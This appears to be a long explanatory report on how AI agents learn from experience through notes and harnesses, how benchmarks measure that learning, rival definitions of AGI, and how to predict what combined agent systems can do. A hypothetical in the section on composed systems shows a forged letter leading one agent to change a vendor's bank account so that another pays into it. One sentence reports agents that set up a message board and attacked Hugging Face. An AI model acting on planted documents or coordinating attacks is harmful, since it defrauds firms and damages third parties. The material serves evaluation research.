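Choosing the right note is difficult, however, as it is with skill files and added weights. An agent can fail to find the right note or follow one that doesn't apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds, in which the same families of task kept returning. The agent scored slightly lower than one without memory when it used every stored lesson for every task, but 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it retrieved only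 lessons from the same family of tasks.

Rewriting may also damage notes. An agent that repeatedly shortens "check the country field before approving a vendor" might end up with "check vendors". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes a model writes from all its experience at once with notes it revises batch by batch, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Users may not notice the decline. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) warns that an agent can keep answering fluently after its records become less precise.

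One safeguard is to retest old abilities after every change. In a company report, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent built on one another only when the procedure included a check for regressions. This resembles replay, but uses the old tasks as tests instead of training examples.

### Separating learning from ability

An agent that does well on its tenth task may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been able to do the tenth all along. Researchers can separate these by running the same system with and without its history. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

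normalised gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, which is a normalised gain of 25 per cent.

Their benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The designers gave the tables obscure names and stored some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

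The simplest system kept its whole history in context. Some had the model maintain a notepad, and others used memory software such as Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts automatically, and ACE, which maintains a written playbook.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
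| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory. That is true of most of these comparisons, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history. The margins of error reach 9 points, so the order near the top is uncertain.

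The gains varied greatly between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1 per cent on sales forecasting and 43.6 per cent on the database task. No system found the underlying pattern in the medical cohort studies, although experts had judged it learnable. Chance correlations seem to have misled the agents. Agents in the database task often kept an early false belief even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

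Asawa and colleagues also measured how much of each gain came from retaining old lessons and how much from adapting to new conditions. They looked at the first problem after conditions changed, when only older lessons could help, and at the problems that followed, when fresh feedback was available. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, so its overall gain came mostly from repeated practice under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained more but adapted less.

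A test can also miss learning if its tasks have too little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks. In one, later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the other, ordinary kind, nothing guaranteed any overlap. It was hard to tell from the ordinary sequences which memory designs were better. Memory often produced only small gains on them and on held-out tasks, and it sometimes made performance worse. A third-party table of the paper's results lists best accuracies of 66.7 per cent on a coding sequence with reusable parts and 44.5 per cent on an ordinary one. The table gives no scores without memory, so neither figure shows how much an agent learned.

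### What newer models gained from experience

The top four entries on the public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic, usually with a 30-minute limit for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and another started each problem with an empty workspace. The weights stayed fixed in both copies.

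The researchers averaged the score of each agent's best solution so far over the time limit. On this measure, all five agents scored higher with a history than without one. The gain ranged from 3.0 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3, with 7.5 for Opus 5 and 6.1 for Sol. But the average advantage of having a history shrank from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 at the deadline. The final solutions of Opus 5 and Sol scored less than a point lower with a history than without one.

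Much of the early lead may have come from a quicker start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its history, and an agent scores zero until it has a working solution. Having a 70-point solution for 9.2 more of the 30 minutes adds about 21 points to the average score, roughly Kimi's entire gain. An agent could start sooner by reusing old code, without understanding the problems any better. In a separate test, agents given relevant written insights from earlier problems started and searched differently, but their final solutions did not consistently improve.

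Experience may also have had little room to improve scores on these problems, because Opus 5 and Sol already averaged about 80 points within the time limit without any history. Saving time is still useful, especially when a company pays for every minute of computation.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer professional work. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. In one task, the agent first lists the bug fixes that affect a company's processor design, then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, and later adapts the fixes and tests them. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of all assignments when it could revise failed work after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 33.2 per cent.

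Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86 per cent of tasks but completed all five in only 23 per cent. This drop could occur without forgetting, since an agent that always had a 75 per cent chance of passing the next assignment would complete all five about 24 per cent of the time. *Continual Learning Exam* did not test the same agents with their memory reset, so its scores cannot show how much the agents retained. The scores do show that the harness matters, because the same six models passed 28.2 per cent of assignments on average in one harness and 16.8 per cent in another, though the two harnesses may differ in more than memory.

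### What products remember

The memory features that companies offered by late 2026 mostly kept records outside the model. According to Transformer, Claude stores information from a user's chats in a separate database and consults it much like an attached file. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as having fixed procedures for memory and skills, but letting the agent choose what to keep within them. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), an independent blog post, recommends three layers of memory for Codex: a file of project instructions that people maintain and review every quarter, memories that Codex creates automatically and that last 90 days, and a custom prompt that preserves important design decisions when Codex summarises a long session.

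In October 2026, Meta released its Muse Wonder models with a feature called Active Memory. Mobile Computing Today (2026) reports that Meta designed the feature to retain relevant information across conversations and retrieve it during later tasks, but cautions that independent testing is needed to show how useful it is.

Remembering facts about a user is different from becoming better at a job. An assistant that remembers that the finance director wants one-page reports will format the next report correctly, but its analysis may be no better. An agent has improved at the job if, after handling a hundred supplier disputes, it recognises weak claims that it used to miss. Some remembered facts also improve the work. For example, knowing which Odoo field holds a vendor's country makes every later check more reliable. To show that a memory feature improves an agent's work, a company would have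 to compare the agent with a copy that lacks its records, using new cases whose answers are not in those records. The reported claims for Active Memory include no such comparison.

### Whether notes are enough

Notes work well when a lesson is a fact or a procedure. One task in *Continual Learning Bench* requires the agent to map radio transmitters that can go silent for long periods. The agent needs a record of earlier scans to keep the silent ones on its map, and the best system improved clearly on this task. An agent can also store a procedure as code. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), stored code helped an agent draw later, harder characters that combine recurring parts.

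Notes also have practical advantages over changes to the weights. A person can read a false note and delete it, but further training has no reliable way to undo errors, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out. A company can also give its notes to a newer model, but it would have to redo any training it did on the old one.

Perceptual skills are harder to write down. A mechanic might note that a worn bearing makes a rough, low grinding sound, but the note would be of little help to a model that can't tell that sound from an ordinary rumble. The character-drawing agent may have had a similar difficulty. It made good use of a breakdown of each character into parts when the researchers supplied one, but with only its memory, it never developed anything as useful. These two conditions aren't fully comparable, because the breakdown also revealed information about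 the character that the agent had to draw.

Notes may also be poor at capturing judgement, since an expert often can't state the rule behind a good decision. The failure to learn from the cohort studies fits this idea, but Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights, and such a method might have failed too. Notes also take time to use, because an agent has to find and read them each time, while a skill in the weights is available at once. Even so, the agents that Qin and colleagues tested saved time overall by keeping records.

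A decisive test would measure whether an agent with fixed weights can keep improving for months at an unfamiliar job. *MetaClaw* (2026) comes closer to this than most benchmarks, with 44 simulated workdays under policies that change through user feedback. A longer version could use an invented job and software, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One copy of the model would start fresh each day, a second would keep notes, and a third would train its weights on the same experience. Every month, researchers would test all three copies on new cases and repeat some from the first month.

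If the copy with notes kept improving and still handled the early cases, fixed weights would not prevent a system from learning that job. If the copy with notes levelled off while the copy with changing weights kept improving, the notes would be what limited it. If both levelled off at the same point, the more likely obstacle would be how the agents decide what to learn from their experience, rather than where they store it.

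## Would these abilities amount to general intelligence?

A system that learns an unfamiliar game as it plays, builds its own tools and keeps notes from one job to the next can do much of what people mean by general intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether such a system would qualify, partly because they define the term differently. Some define it by how well a system performs, others by how efficiently it learns, how closely its abilities match a person's, or how much paid work it can do.

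### Performance across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. An agent's intelligence is then

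the sum, over every environment a computer could simulate, of 2^(−*K*) × the agent's expected total reward

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts for 1,024 times less.

This weighting rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. The measure also rewards breadth. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

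The measure doesn't depend on how an agent works, and it puts agents on a scale with no point at which intelligence becomes general. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weighting. An office with its staff, software and customers takes an enormous number of bits to describe, so it gets very little weight, and an agent could score well but be useless there.

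### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone proves little, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been able to learn it. A chess program may only show that its programmers were intelligent. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skills. In simplified form, its score on one task is

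skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over a system's possible courses of training and a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people value.

Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long. Prior knowledge is the share of that program a system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice, measured against the same 1,000 bits. The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the program found neither in the system's starting knowledge nor in the simplest program that would have handled all the practice cases.

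System A starts with 100 bits and gets 300 from practice, which leaves 600 missing. System B starts with 500 and also gets 300 from practice, which leaves 200. If both reach the same skill, which we can count as 1, their scores are

- System A: 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5
- System B: 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.25

The two systems do the task equally well after equal practice, but A's score is six times B's. B's head start lowers B's score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and reducing the numerator.

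These quantities are also impossible to calculate for a real system. Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge, giving them the same tasks and target skill level, and seeing which needs less experience to reach it. This is hard with language models because of what they may have learned in pretraining. ARC Prize uses the same idea to define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

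### A human profile and an economic test

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human intelligence test results, and weight each at 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories.

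In the memory tests, the system must, for example, recall the name of a person it met yesterday, or produce a balance sheet in a format that the user explained earlier in the week. A system with full marks on everything else and none on these tests would score 90 per cent, short of the 100 per cent required for AGI.

The total can hide such a gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being adequate in every area, and combines the scores in several ways that penalize weak areas to different degrees. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests predict the rest fairly well. That prediction can fail badly for a model, as GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory show.

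OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). Because this definition concerns results, a system trained separately for every common occupation could in principle meet it, even if it never learned anything new afterward. A system that matched a well-educated adult could still fail to meet it, because no single adult can outperform the specialists in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this difference and say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

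### The argument that human generality is an illusion

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, think general intelligence is the wrong aim because human intelligence is not general either. Evolution fitted people for the tasks they needed to survive, and people cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, who they argue is called brilliant because other people are worse, even though he is not good at chess compared with the best programs.

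They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem. One method can therefore outperform another only on some problems. They argue that, with limited resources, a specialized system will usually outperform one that has to cover everything.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argued that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

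A better reply is that generality comes in degrees. Chollet points out that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, but the problems that arise in our universe are a small and unusual selection. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for life on the savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball. The body would not survive on Venus, and the mind is "general" only in a similarly limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, but people often use the word that way, as when they call a shop that doesn't sell everything a general store. The chess example also shows that human skill has a low ceiling, not that people can learn only a few kinds of thing, since Carlsen could have studied law.

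Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect it to come from a variety of specialised models, because they think an AI that predicts protein structures should not also have to do laundry.

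This proposal is less new than it seems. Like ARC Prize's definition, it concerns learning, and it is at least as broad because it covers everything humans can do. It doesn't define what makes a task "useful". Its more valuable point is that measurement shouldn't stop at human performance, because machines already exceed it in chess and other fields.

### Three systems under each definition

One way to compare the definitions is to apply them to three kinds of system: a model with fixed weights that learns well in context, the same model in a harness where it can make tools and save notes, and a network of agents that each have limited abilities.

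| Definition | Model that learns in context | Same model with harness and self-made tools | Network of limited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance across environments | Intelligent to a degree, but weaker where success depends on events that no longer fit in the context | More intelligent if the tools and notes improve its results | As intelligent as its results as a whole |
| Efficient acquisition of skills | Partly, for skills it can learn within one context | Further, but anything engineers supplied counts as prior knowledge | Only if the network itself acquires new skills |
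| Human profile | No, because it has no long-term memory | Possibly, if saved notes count as memory | Possibly as a whole, though no member would pass |
| Most paid work | No, because it can only produce text | Only if it outperforms people at most jobs | The same condition, applied to the network |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Only if it can learn to beat people at everything they do | The same condition, with its tools included | A promising form, if it adapts quickly |

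Chollet's definition does not penalize a model with fixed weights for forgetting between tasks, because his formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system begins each new task without anything it learned on the previous one. He notes that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. But the range of tasks humans can learn includes jobs that take months to master, and the agents that Asawa and colleagues tested missed most of the improvement available from experience. A model that learns a game in an afternoon has shown the right kind of ability, but only over a small part of that range.

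François Chollet's account of intelligence applies closely to tools that AI systems make for themselves. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and says that only the system has intelligence. On this view, a program that looks up vendors' countries is skilled at one task, and a system that writes that program for an unfamiliar database, without help, shows evidence of intelligence.

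The definitions differ most over the network. For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that turns a history of events into a next action, so a network that acts as a unit counts as one agent. Chollet also observes that markets and companies fit many accepted definitions of intelligence, and that the main reason people don't call them intelligent is that they are not human-like enough. But a network that only passes work among fixed specialists acquires no skills. It could confirm the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which concerns what a network can do, and still show little intelligence in Chollet's sense.

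### Whether the harness is part of what we judge

Several of these answers depend on what we count as part of the system. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, which Chollet gives as an example of a task beyond ordinary human memory. On paper, anyone who knows the method can do it with a hundred small multiplications and some addition. Most of us would say that the person did the calculation and the paper held the intermediate results. We would give less credit to someone who used a calculator, and none to someone who copied the answer from a sheet.

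In a harness, saved notes work like the paper, and a program that runs code works like the calculator. A strategy that engineers wrote for a particular game is closer to the answer sheet. So it makes little sense to count or exclude the harness as a whole.

Chollet's formula suggests a fairer method. Testers may decide what the system includes, but everything it includes at the start counts as prior knowledge. A harness designed around one kind of game would add a lot of prior knowledge, while a setting that only preserves a model's own reasoning would add almost none.

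The boundary of the system can also be drawn too widely. If a bank's engineers add a tool whenever its agent gets stuck, the bank, engineers and agent together can learn almost anything, but only because the engineers can. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developers. Similarly, if people build the new services in Drexler's network, the network has not acquired the skill by itself.

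The boundary would be too narrow if it left out the harness entirely. A model can't press a key or open a file without a harness, whereas a person can still act and learn without paper. Every test of an agent therefore also tests a harness, even if that harness is as minimal as ARC Prize's. Chollet grants that people also become more general when they pool their efforts or use outside aids. So an agent with notes and software should be compared with a person who has the same aids, and the result applies to the agent as a whole, not to the model alone.

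### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, whose chips had trained the model, announced that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, he pointed to four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and said that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would soon come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* says this was his second such declaration of the year and that the first cited the popularity of AI agents.

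None of these reports gives a definition from Huang. His reasons are about what the systems accomplish and how widely people use them, so they come closest to OpenAI's economic definition. But rapid progress and popularity don't show that AI outperforms people at most paid work, and Huang has a commercial interest in the claim.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. He presented the launch as the start of the "AGI era" without saying that Astra is AGI. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer, takes OpenAI's silence on that point as a sign of doubt.

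When ARC Prize reported Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, it called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to be able to acquire *any* skill a human can, and the ARC-AGI-3 games test only a few. ARC Prize had already said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result.

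Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, disagreed with both Huang and Brockman. According to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, he said such a claim needs a clear definition of AGI and convincing evidence that a system meets it. That objection doesn't depend on any one definition, though Marcus did co-author *A Definition of AGI*, which offers a definition and a way to test it.

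*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies that test to the claim that AI already matches a well-educated adult, and finds that the systems in the 2025 study do not pass. Those results are too old to show whether Astra would pass. Long-term memory would probably be the hardest part for Astra, because its weights are fixed, and its score would depend on whether the testers let it use saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to test the underlying abilities, not tasks that a system can pass by compensating for a missing one, which suggests that they might not allow notes.

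Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, prefers the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, according to Entrepreneur. The phrase is a contradiction under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a system with even one serious gap doesn't qualify as AGI. Legg and Hutter's measure allows for jagged AGI, since high rewards in some environments can make up for low rewards in others.

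## Predicting what a system that combines skills can do

Whether or not people call a system generally intelligent, they need to know what it can do before they release it or rely on it. Evaluators usually test one model in one harness, with a fixed set of tools. Users then run the same model in other harnesses, give it skill files written after the tests, and connect it to agents from other firms. The combined system may have abilities that the tests could not reveal.

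### When every part passes

Suppose a firm wants to be sure that its software can't send money to a bank account that no employee has approved. It uses two agents. The records agent can edit vendors' details but has no payment tool, so it passes the safety test. The payments agent can send money, but only to the account number in a vendor's record. It passes too, because the testers fill in those records and use only approved accounts.

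After deployment, the records agent reads a forged letter saying that a vendor has changed banks and updates the account number. The payments agent then pays the next invoice into the new account. Each agent does only what it could already do when tested, but together they do what the firm had tried to rule out.

A single addition can also turn a task that a system nearly always fails into one it usually completes. Suppose an agent succeeds at the three steps of a task 90, 10 and 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task about 8 per cent of the time. A skill file that raised its success rate on the second step to 90 per cent would raise the total to about 73 per cent. An evaluator who had tested only the whole task would have thought the system was far from mastering it, even though it was weak at only one step.

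### What additions after training are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such additions by estimating how much more training computation would produce the same improvement. If a model scores 60 on a test and 70 with a new tool, and would need five times as much training computation to score 70 without the tool, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

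One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20 times. The table gives some of the other estimates.

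| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times higher |
| An agent that searches among possible solutions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times higher |
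| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and any extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000, which many organisations that could never train such a model could afford. A developer therefore can't assume that it will make the next large improvement to its model itself.

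These estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator doesn't improve a model's legal reasoning, for example, whereas more training tends to help with all kinds of tasks. Developers now train models to use tools and reason step by step before release, so users can no longer gain much by adding those two abilities. But the results that Li and colleagues got with human-written skill files show that additions after release can still help a great deal.

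### How much depends on the harness

METR, which tests advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple harnesses understated what models could do in commercial products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a basic loop of acting and reading the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where extra model calls suggest and rate possible actions.

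Neither product did significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7 per cent of samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result. One possible reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a task by offering further help, even though no user was present.

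Other comparisons found large differences when the same model was run in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for single models on another coding test. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 23.2 to 38.8 per cent for GPT-4o on coding tasks, and 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". The second range is much narrower, but it is only weak evidence that better models depend less on their harness, because it mixes two models.

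In other studies, the harness affected running time and token use more than the quality of results. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment banking work, the harness had a modest effect on scores but substantially changed running time. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

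The choice of harness may matter mainly when one harness fails to give the model something the task requires. That would explain why GPT-6 Astra scored so much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that preserved its reasoning. Some reported differences may also be due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness could move GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, but estimated the noise in a single run at about two tasks.

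A harness also limits how long a model can work. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in March 2026 that each doubling of the token budget on cybersecurity tasks added about the same amount to the success rate. If each doubling added 5 percentage points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 80 million tokens would add 25 points but use 32 times as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, agents solved about 8 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens. A low score may therefore mean that the test ended too early.

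### How coordination could begin suddenly

Testing agents one at a time may miss a change in how they work together. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how a population of agents could suddenly start to divide up work, even though no single agent had improved.

In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each either goes ahead or defers. If both go ahead, they get in each other's way, like two programmers editing the same file, and each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose at random average only 2.5, so they do better if they can settle which one goes ahead.

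The agents decide who goes ahead by reputation. Each agent has a record of the roles it has taken, which its partner can read imperfectly. The agent whose record leans more towards going ahead does so, and the other defers. If one agent has gone ahead slightly more often by chance, its partners tend to defer to it, so it goes ahead again and its record leans further. But old entries in the record fade, which pulls the agent back towards having no fixed role.

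The "loop gain" measures which effect is stronger. It is the product of four factors: how strongly actions build up in an agent's record before they fade, how well agents interpret what they read, how clearly an agent's record reaches its partners, and how strongly the task favours fixed roles. If the gain is below 1, chance differences between agents die out. If it is above 1, they grow until the population settles into stable roles.

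This makes the change sudden. Suppose the gain is 0.9 and the company running the network reduces the noise in the records by a fifth. The gain becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and roles start to form. Pairing agents whose records are very different, instead of pairing them at random, can double the gain. Neither change would affect any agent's score on a test it takes alone. If the network handles many kinds of task that favour fixed roles equally strongly, roles appear in all of them at once.

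Testing single agents would still be useful, because agents that are bad enough at interpreting the records never develop roles, however well the network connects them. If the network changed slowly enough, someone with access to the records could also tell that it was approaching the threshold. Below the threshold, the spread (variance) of the agents' records is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − gain), so it doubles as the gain rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

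These results come from equations and simulations, not from experiments on AI agents. The theory assumes that agents present their records honestly and follow a simple rule, and Puelma Touzel expects that language-model agents will not fit such a theory without changes. The game shows only that agents can earn more by taking complementary roles, and the paper goes a step further by equating this with patchwork AGI. The agents that set up a message board and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that unplanned coordination can happen, but not that it follows these equations.

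### Reasons to expect predictable behaviour

The worry that abilities might appear without warning predates AI agents. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts roughly how many skills a larger model can combine, but not which combinations it will master first.

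Lu and colleagues offered a more reassuring view in 2024. According to Roitblat's *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), they argued that language models only follow instructions and cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the related idea that the abilities people call emergent are forms of in-context learning. If so, a model's new abilities would come from something in its context that people could inspect.

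Later evidence contradicts the broad form of this claim, since Astra worked out the rules and goals of ARC-AGI-3 games that nobody had explained to it. A weaker claim, that models do much better with good instructions, fits the evidence from skill files. These files helped agents when people wrote them, but not when the agents wrote their own without practice.

Even if Lu and colleagues were right, a deployed system might still be unpredictable. A skill file is an instruction, and an agent that follows instructions may find new ones after its release. To predict what the agent could do, an evaluator would have to know which instructions it might find.

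Systems built from separate parts leave records people can read, which is a better reason for optimism. After the mistaken payment, the firm could trace the new account number to the records agent's edit, and the edit to the forged letter. It could not have traced these events by looking at a model's weights.

Records can also show how a system passed a test, which the score alone can't do, as Roitblat points out. One of his examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works, but it would have to start again for a larger board. Someone who notices that each domino covers one square of each colour, and that the missing corners are the same colour, can answer for a board with any even number of squares per side. An evaluator who saw which method an agent had used could predict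 how it would do on the larger board.

Evaluators can also try to estimate a system's performance from its parts, most simply by adding up average effects. If a model averages 60 points across several harnesses, and one of those harnesses scores 3 points above average across several models, the estimate for that pair is 63. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 in Claude Code scored about 7 points below such an estimate, while GLM-5.3-Flash in the harness Goose scored 4.6 points above. Errors of this size are tolerable for a rough forecast but larger than the differences between many competing models. Forecasts for untested pairs would probably be worse, because these averages included the pairs' own scores.

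Estimates for long tasks can be much further off. They can be far too high, as they were for the chains of four tasks that Zhang and colleagues gave their model, or too low if they ignore a part of the system that catches mistakes. An agent that gets each of three steps right 80 per cent of the time completes all three 51 per cent of the time. If a reliable checker gives it a second try at each failed step, it completes all three 88 per cent of the time.

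### What evaluators can do, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to test the combination that people will use, with its real tools, skill files, permissions and partner agents. In the payment example, the firm would put both agents in a copy of its accounting system and send them the forged letter. But ten optional tools or skill files can be combined in 1,024 ways, so running a $200 test on all of them would cost about $205,000. Evaluators have to choose which combinations to test, and the payment example shows why it is easy to leave out ones that look harmless.

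For claims about a model rather than a product, evaluators can test it in several harnesses and report the range. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why this can be better than adding tasks. They measure how far a ranking of models reflects lasting differences between them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*t* × *h*))

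*M* is the variation due to lasting differences between models, *T* is the variation due to some models suiting some tasks, *H* is the equivalent for harnesses, and *E* is all other variation. The test uses *t* tasks and *h* harnesses. Suppose *M* and *H* are 1, *T* is 4 and *E* is 10. A test with 200 tasks in one harness has a reliability of 0.48, and adding tasks could not raise it above 0.5. Running 50 tasks in each of four harnesses takes the same number of attempts and gives a reliability of 0.72.

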